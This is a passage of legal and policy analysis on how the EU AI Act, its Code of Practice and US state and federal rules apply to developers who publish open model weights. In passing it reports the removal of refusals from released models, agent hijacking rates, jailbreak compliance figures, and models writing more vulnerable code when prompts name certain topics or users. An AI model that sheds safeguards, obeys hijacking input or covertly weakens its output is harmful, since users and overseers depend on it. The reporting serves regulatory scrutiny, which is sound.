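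Hosts would then have a narrower duty than full liability for their customers. They would remove versions that an authority had identified as exceeding the level, keep records of who rents very large amounts of computing power, and respond quickly to warnings. Developers in other countries could still publish a model that the rule would have stopped. Governments would therefore need agreements with those countries, and defenders would still have to prepare for the release.

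## Working out the duties under European Union law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some duties, unless the model carries systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

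The Act leaves several of these terms vague. The European Commission (2025) explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who reads the Act differently should be ready to defend that reading.

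### A general-purpose model on the EU market

A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks. No list of tasks would settle which models qualify, so the Commission uses a rough test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It normally counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow task.

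By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would therefore have taken about

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹ weights) × (5.5 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

This is less than a quarter of the threshold, so their developers probably have no duties under this part of the Act.

A developer, wherever it is located, places a model on the market by making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Offering the model as a free download counts, and so does uploading the weights to a public repository. The European Commission regards the developer who uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository, as the model's provider.

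A developer can stay outside the Act by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. A European business that adopts a foreign open-weight model should check the licence for such an exclusion, because it could take on a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them.

### A free and open-source licence

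To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. It must also publish the weights, information about the architecture, and information about how to use the model. The table shows how the European Commission's reading of these conditions applies to common licence terms and ways of earning money.

| Term or practice | Effect on the exemption |
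|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | None |
| Modified versions must carry the same licence | None |
| Users must verify their identity before downloading | None, if the check does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country |
| The licence forbids uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | None, if the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria |
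| The developer sells optional support or a premium version | None |
| Only researchers or non-commercial users may use the model | Lost |
| Users may not modify or redistribute the model | Lost |
| Companies above a certain number of users need another licence | Lost |
| Commercial users must pay | Lost |
| The model is available only on the developer's own platform, which charges users or shows them paid advertisements | Lost |

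A model could pass the Act's test without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the Act's test does not require training code or detailed information about the data, and it allows some bans on dangerous uses.

The Commission is not entirely consistent on use restrictions. In one passage it allows no limits on use beyond attribution and sharing under similar terms, but in a later one it accepts restrictions for safety. A developer that prohibits only a few seriously dangerous uses can probably still rely on the exemption. A developer with a long acceptable use policy, such as one that also protects its commercial interests, should not count on it.

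A gated download may qualify for the open-source exemption if anyone who proves their identity can get access. Weights released only to approved laboratories probably do not qualify, because the Commission understands access as a right of "anyone interested". The safest forms of gated release are therefore likely to require more paperwork than a full release. Offering a paid API alongside free weights should not affect the exemption, since nobody has to buy it.

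### Duties that fall away and duties that remain

Under the exemption, developers do not have to provide technical documentation to the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission, a developer who publishes the weights with good instructions has already provided much of the transparency that these duties are meant to achieve.

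| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
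| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The exemption frees developers from the formal documentation, but it relieves them of less than it appears to. To qualify, they must publish the model's capabilities, its limitations, the types of input and output it handles, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. This gives users much of what a business would want to know.

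The two remaining duties concern training data, about which the weights reveal little. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' reservations of their works from text and data mining. Developers must also publish a summary of the content used in training. This is less than the Open Source Initiative asks for, but it will require some disclosure from developers who have said nothing about their data.

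### When a model carries systemic risk

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. By the rule of thumb above, a model that uses 104 billion weights for each token, as Kimi K3 does, would pass this threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. A model that uses 20 billion weights for each token would need about 83 trillion.

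Developers must count all the computing that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning. They must also count the computing used to generate private training data with a model, even data they later threw away. They may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model from which they distilled this one. A distilled model can therefore stay far below 10²⁵ floating-point operations while keeping much of the larger model's ability. The Commission can still designate it as carrying systemic risk because of its capabilities or its impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

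The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would therefore count as one model, because Z.AI made both from the same base. The compute used for each version is added to the total, so a developer can cross the threshold by improving a model it has already released.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Since developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before the main training run. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission months before deciding whether to publish the weights.

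The developer may argue in its notification that the model does not carry systemic risk. It has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The most promising argument for many open-weight developers is that their model is well behind the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as models improve. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk category. This rule is sensible for open weights because users can easily remove most safeguards.

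### Affordances in the Code of Practice

The Act states the systemic-risk duties only broadly, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show how they comply. Those that comply by other means must explain them and may face more requests for information. The systemic-risk part is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

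An appendix on sources of systemic risk lists capabilities, propensities, and "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The last category includes "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". It also covers access to tools, computing power and physical systems, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and the balance between attack and defence. A signatory has to consider these factors when it identifies its model's risks, so it cannot treat the form of release as a business decision to make after the safety work is over.

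The list includes distribution, tools and guardrails, three of the four factors that Sharkey and colleagues proposed in 2023. The fourth, online training, appears only indirectly, as an ability to learn new tasks. Like Sharkey and colleagues, the drafters class a model's ability to use tools as a capability and treat its access to tools separately. But the Code does not define "affordance", and the combined heading leaves unclear which entries are affordances and which are "other" sources. The vulnerability of the surrounding society, for instance, is not a resource that a model can use, so assessors should not assume that the word has its narrower meaning here.

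Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter test a model's affordances, describe them in a report to the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models), and monitor them after release. They must also update the report if a change in affordances, such as access to more tools, materially undermines their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. If they deliberately change a model, they must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version.

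This is close to the audit of every expansion in affordances that Sharkey and colleagues wanted, although minor changes do not trigger it. The drafters do not specifically mention a developer that has hosted a model and then decides to publish its weights, but their list includes release strategy, so the developer should assume that it needs a new assessment before releasing them.

### Before an open release

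Under the Safety and Security chapter, signatories must test a model using at least the skill and resources that people likely to misuse it would have. The methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, scaffolding and more computing power when the model runs. For a model with public weights, this amounts to a worst-case evaluation. Signatories must also test whether their safeguards withstand fine-tuning and jailbreaks, and choose safeguards that suit the form of release.

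A signatory may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable with a margin for error. The margin must allow for later improvements in capability, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and safeguards that people get around. If the risks are too high, the signatory has to restrict or delay the release, improve the safeguards and assess the model again. The suggested measures include keeping the weights private at first.

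Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The developer can go without them if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is as safe as a suitable reference model. The drafters consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Z.AI planned to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, which is only ten business days, although its tests may have started earlier.

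A model can serve as a reference model only if the developer has enough information about it to have carried out a full risk assessment. The model must also either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed such an assessment. Having a competitor's weights will often not be enough. A developer therefore cannot avoid outside evaluation merely by pointing to an equally dangerous model that people can already download.

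The timing of the report to the AI Office suits hosted models better than open ones. The developer must deliver the report by the time the model reaches the market, but may take up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and sends an interim version. If the AI Office found a serious mistake in the full report, a developer hosting the model could still withdraw it, but one that had published the weights up to three weeks earlier could not recall the copies already downloaded.

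Signatories must protect unreleased weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them. Protection serves little purpose after that, but an earlier leak would defeat a staged release. A developer that publishes a model without a sensitive module should keep protecting the complete version.

A model is exempt from the security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would have little reason to steal it. As open-weight models improve, the exemption will cover more closed models, so one company's release can reduce another company's duties. But the exemption includes no method for comparing models with different strengths. A model with weaker general scores might still be better at designing cyberattacks, and its developer would be unwise to leave it unprotected. The exemption applies only to security, so the developer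 must still evaluate the model and monitor it after release.

### After an open release

Post-market monitoring means gathering information about a model while it is on the market. The host of a model can study its own logs, but an open-weight developer has to rely on the other methods suggested in the Safety and Security chapter, including user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, dialogue with affected groups, and searches of software repositories, public forums and known malware. An open-weight developer that also runs its own service with the model must monitor that service.

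Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights can satisfy the first requirement but does not automatically satisfy the second, although evaluators could make a version with fewest safeguards themselves with some effort. Signatories do not have to provide this access for a model that is as safe as a suitable reference model.

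Developers must report serious incidents after learning that their model was involved. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Because developers rely on others to tell them about incidents, signatories must inform users and companies that modify the model about any direct reporting channels, though a criminal with a private copy will not use them.

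It is also unclear when monitoring of an open-weight model should end. Under the Code's glossary, it ends with "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". A developer could remove the model's files from a repository and claim to have retired it, even while others continued to distribute copies. The purpose of the duty suggests that monitoring should continue, because the risk would be much the same the day after the files were removed.

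### Two opposite complaints

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected that a draft of the Code placed lighter duties on developers who release weights than on those who host their models, even though hosts can still intervene. The final Code partly addresses this objection by requiring both groups to do the same evaluations before release. Open-weight developers will also find it harder to show that the risk is acceptable, because they must account for people removing safeguards and cannot correct mistakes later.

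The imbalance remains after release. Security duties end when the weights become public, while a host has to monitor its service and withdraw a model that proves too dangerous. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because requiring developers to do the impossible would protect nobody. But the drafters could have required other feasible steps, such as agreeing an emergency plan with repositories and hosting companies before the release, or sending the full report to the AI Office before anyone can download the weights.

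The opposite complaint, that the duties are too heavy for organisations that give their models away, is weak for models without systemic risk. Developers of these models need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and a free licence is no reason to treat the owners of that content worse.

The objection is stronger above 10²⁵ operations, where the open-source exemption disappears all at once. Under the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a signatory that has lost the exemption usually has 14 days to answer further questions from companies building on the model, and must keep old versions of its documentation for ten years after placing the model on the market. Evaluation and outside testing cost much more than these duties. The experts who led drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.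 In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

Their proposal is better than a general exemption for open models. It would relieve developers whose models are large but no longer near the frontier, whereas a general exemption would also cover leading models, which a free licence does not make less dangerous. Smaller companies can already report in less detail. Meta decided not to sign the Code, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Mistral, which also publishes weights, did sign.

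### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes it under a free licence. A start-up then fine-tunes it with 10²⁴ operations and sells a chatbot based on the result.

The original model is at five times the systemic-risk threshold, so the developer loses the open-source exemption. The developer must notify the Commission, prepare all the documentation, and evaluate and reduce the risks. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. The licence matters only if the Commission accepts an argument that the model does not carry systemic risk.

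The start-up's position depends on how much it changed the model. In the European Commission's view, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission asks whether the modifier used more than a third of the original training compute:

threshold = (5 × 10²⁵) / 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

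The start-up used 10²⁴ operations, which is 2% of the original compute and about 6% of the threshold. It therefore does not become a model provider.

| Party | Position under the guidelines | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk | All the model duties |
| Start-up | Modifier below the threshold, and provider of the chatbot | The rules for AI systems, but none of the model duties |
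| Repository | Host of the files | None of the model duties |

The start-up still has to follow the rules for its product. For instance, chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated systems since 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

If the start-up had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have exceeded the threshold and become the provider of a new model with systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission and take on the risk duties itself. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary would need to cover only the modification.

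Modifiers often do not know how much compute went into the original model. If they cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a standard figure instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the start-up is still below it. For other general-purpose models, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

A modifier can exceed this lower figure only because it does not know how much compute the original model took. Suppose the original model had taken 5 × 10²⁴ operations and carried no systemic risk. If the start-up knew this, its threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴, and its 10²⁴ operations would fall below it. If it neither knew the figure nor could estimate it, the same 10²⁴ operations would be about 30 times the limit. An open-weight developer can spare its users this problem by publishing its training compute, even where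 the exemption means it need not document the figure.

The one-third test's bigger weakness is that a small modification can be dangerous. The Financial Times removed the refusals from Llama 3.3 with a tiny fraction of the compute that would have made the newspaper a provider. The test is only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that such a modification significantly changed the systemic risk. But the Commission has given modifiers little reason to expect this, and wrote in 2025 that few modifications met the criterion.

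The Commission would make large modifiers responsible partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of small, cheap modifications, including the removal of refusals, and assess them before release. That division of responsibility is reasonable for a model with systemic risk, but it does not help with a model below the threshold, whose developer has no duty to evaluate it, or with a model that many people modify in turn without any of them using a third of the original compute.

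### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now request information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A recall order could make a developer take down its files, but it would not remove private copies.

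The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

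Mondaq reports that some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and that others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (11 October 2026) instead says that more than 30 companies' replies concerned safety and security. It adds that some of these companies were Chinese and that a request does not in itself establish a violation.

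The Commission has not named the recipients. Some of them may well publish their models' weights, because the duty to summarise training content applies to open models and many of the leading Chinese developers release their weights. This is an inference, and none of these accounts mentions a request about a particular open-weight release.

The companies named since then were asked about safety incidents instead. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission wanted more details from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their practices. OpenAI has also published open-weight models, but the incidents that made headlines involved systems the companies ran themselves.

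Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare, including how much compute they used. Open weights make part of this easier, because anyone can count a published model's parameters. But developers usually keep the number of training tokens secret, and without it, outsiders cannot tell with confidence whether a model near the threshold of 10²⁵ operations exceeds it.

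## Working out the duties in the United States and China

In the United States, the most definite duties come from California, New York and Illinois, which have passed very similar laws for developers of the models that take the most computing power to train. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the heaviest duties in the Illinois law begin a year later. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the technology distributor Carahsoft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of such advanced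 models will offer them in those states as well as everywhere else.

### Publishing weights as deployment

All three laws apply their release duties when a developer deploys a model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the text of SB 53, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words. Publishing a model's weights is deployment because people who download them can do all of these things with the model. Offering the model through an API is also deployment.

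The laws make an exception for access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore give security partners an early copy, as Z.AI said it would do with GLM-5.3, without that counting as deployment. Illinois extends the exception to research, so it would exempt a gated download for scientists studying how a model works. California and New York would exempt that download only if the study counts as evaluation. The exception cannot plausibly cover a download open to everyone.

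Publishing a model's weights may trigger fewer duties than expected if the developer has already hosted the model. In all three states, a developer that deploys a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time of release if the model is new or "substantially modified". If a developer hosts a model in March and publishes its weights unchanged in September, the model is neither new nor modified, so on a literal reading the developer owes no second report. A large developer must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model. That review should cover the decision to publish weights, because making a model available for copying is a form of deployment. But the public may see no new document when the developer publishes the weights and gives up control of the model.

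### Who has duties

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. By the rule of thumb of six operations per token for each weight in use, Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights per token, would reach the threshold after

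10²⁶ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or about 160 trillion. Amazon's Ergo, which uses 55 billion weights per token, would need about 300 trillion. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Long reinforcement learning could raise such totals a good deal, and many developers keep them secret. Even so, many well-known open-weight models probably fall outside the state laws.

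A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. New York originally used a measure based on computing but switched to revenue to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Only large developers have to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, so a start-up with rich investors but little revenue could train a frontier model and publish its weights with a report that gives only the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any conditions on use.

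The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It therefore appears to cover a foreign developer whose weights New Yorkers download, though the state may find it hard to collect a fine. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

California and New York count a person as a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Companies that only use, host, license or build on other people's models are therefore not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out, and neither are most people who fine-tune a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes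 the weights, and somebody else removes its refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing power. The altered version is arguably still a frontier model, because the total includes the original training, but the person who altered it has none of a frontier developer's duties.

New York and Illinois forbid large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names the company's owners and contacts. But the penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement on file, and neither law defines "large frontier model". Legislators probably meant to penalize only large frontier developers. Read literally, though, the penalty clause could reach a cloud company that runs a foreign model whose developer never filed, so hosts should still check it.

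### Before and after a release

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Transparency report at release | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Summary of risk assessments at release | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
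| Disclosure statement | No | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Large developers, every year from 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

A large developer's framework has to cover how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects weights it has not released. At each release, the developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can do this in a model card.

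None of the three states sets a level of danger above which a developer must keep the weights private. A large developer chooses its own level and must then stick to it, because breaking its own framework is a violation. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Illinois's auditors may discourage that, but their task is to check compliance, and a vague framework is easy to comply with.

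The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some of what worries people about open weights. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who closely directs a model while it writes an attack on a browser seems to fall outside the definition, however great the damage. Researchers have shown that GLM-5.3 can do something close to this.

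Under the definition, developers may disregard the risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, but only "from a source other than a foundation model". They can compare their model with textbooks and search engines, but they cannot excuse its risks by pointing to other open-weight models. The states have therefore chosen a world without foundation models as the baseline for marginal risk.

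After release, a developer must report critical safety incidents. In all three states, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification of them, counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. A developer must therefore report it if someone steals its private weights and uses them to injure one person. If the developer published the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them, the modification was authorised, so the same injury would probably not be reportable on this ground. To be reportable, it would have to result from a loss of control or reach the catastrophic scale. The developer of an open-weight model may also take much longer than 72 hours to learn of an incident.

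In New York and Illinois, fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The $1 million is a maximum in New York's bill, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the state's fines as starting at that amount. Both states' penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that publishes no transparency report has broken the law but does not face these fines.

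These laws may not last in their present form. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his later policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development. California and New York could be main targets. The state duties remain in force until Congress or a court acts.

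### The bill California rejected

SB 53 followed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened the working group whose recommendations led to SB 53. A committee of the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

Supporters of open models objected strongly to the shutdown rule. Before training a model covered by the bill, developers had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The AI Alliance, a group of companies and other organisations that favour open AI, took this to mean stopping the model and everything derived from it. In a letter quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), its members pointed out that developers lose control of a model once someone else downloads it.

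The shutdown duty did not extend to downloaded copies. If it had, that objection would have been decisive. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a full shutdown means stopping the training, together with any models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, had said that the shutdown rule applied only to models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The confusion is understandable, because one earlier version was harder to follow. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a LessWrong forum post, quotes wording that referred to all copies and derivatives on computers within the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or of anyone operating a computing cluster.

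The bill's treatment of derivatives would have affected open-weight developers more. A derivative could be an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, or a copy that somebody had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from doing so, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

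The bill would also have required the developer to describe how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which it defined to include fine-tuning, access to tools or data, and the removal of safeguards. For a model with public weights, this would have amounted to a legal duty to run a worst-case evaluation. A law has good reason to treat fine-tuning and adding tools together, since a person with the weights can do both.

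Someone who modified a model became its developer only if they fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That computing threshold is 30% of the one for a covered model, close to the one-third test in the European Commission's guidelines. Wiener said that developers would not be liable for a model somebody else had significantly fine-tuned. But a person who strips out a model's refusals in ten minutes uses far less computing power than the threshold, so the original developer would have had to plan for that change. The clause on fine-tuned derivatives is badly worded, and one could read it as covering only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. That reading would exempt the cheap changes that matter most, so it was probably not intended.

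SB 1047 would still have allowed developers to release open-weight models. Its duties applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and the standard was reasonable care. A developer could have published a model that did badly at dangerous tasks even after retraining. The bill would have severely restricted the release of a dangerous model, because almost no safeguard survives someone determined to remove it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This was a fair criticism of the threshold, but SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ figure and dropped the rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The legislators did write into SB 53 that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation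 may then be needed. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions.

### The federal government

Federal policy has generally favoured open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open-weight models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence of marginal risk and be ready to act. This advice created no duties for developers.

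In January 2025 the Department of Commerce issued the first export rule to control the weights of the most advanced models. Companies would have needed a licence to send a model's weights to many countries if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

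The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in favour of openness. It described open models as strategically valuable because they could become worldwide standards in business and research, and it called on the government to create a supportive environment for them. It left developers to decide whether to release a model openly. The plan is a statement of policy, so it does not authorise a release or protect a developer from state law.

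By 2026 officials were more worried about models from China. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese open-weight models to banning all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The administration cited national security. The report described what the White House intended, not a rule in force.

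A ban of this kind would do little against foreign criminals, who can keep using copies they already have. It would mainly affect American cloud companies and their customers, so its justification depends on whether the banned model endangers its users. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, collects evidence that some Chinese models do. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Anthropic's Opus 4. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked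 for the US government.

The institute also says that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state, and that a user cannot easily prove there is none. This supports testing particular models before using them in a power station or a government office, but it gives less support to a general ban, because a company translating its product descriptions faces hardly any of these dangers. The institute reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under common jailbreaks, against 8% for American reference models. That difference matters less when the weights are open, because somebody who holds the weights of any model can usually remove its refusals anyway.

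It is unclear how the US government would respond if an American company planned to publish the weights of a leading model. Graham Webster of Stanford notes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the leading American developers do not release their best models openly, so the question has not come up. The government has, however, intervened over closed models. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that on 12 June the Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5. A developer with a comparable model should therefore speak to the department before publishing the weights, even though the Action Plan leaves the decision to developers.

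### What the companies want

In July 2026, 25 technology companies, investors and foundations signed a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Dell and Palantir were among the signatories, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

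The signatories accept that open weights carry distinct risks but think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that open models let start-ups and researchers compete with large AI companies, and let many people look for vulnerabilities and build safeguards. They also deny that closed models are inherently safer, and compare the debate to the one over open-source software in the 1980s.

The argument about driving innovation overseas is strongest against a rule that would stop American developers from publishing. It is weaker against a ban on particular Chinese models, which are already overseas, though such a ban would still reduce competition. In 2023, Seger and colleagues identified a weakness in the comparison with software, which is that outsiders can fix a fault in a program much more easily than a dangerous ability in a model.

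Most of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Microsoft sells access to such models through its cloud. The Decoder reports that many signatories want to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what a disinterested expert would conclude, though these interests don't make its arguments wrong.

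OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Both companies lose business to these cheaper competitors. If the report is right, OpenAI's two positions are hard to reconcile, unless it objects only to restrictions on American models. Anthropic also made part of its case in public when its researchers warned about the release of GLM-5.3.

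The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute hopes this would draw developers away from Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

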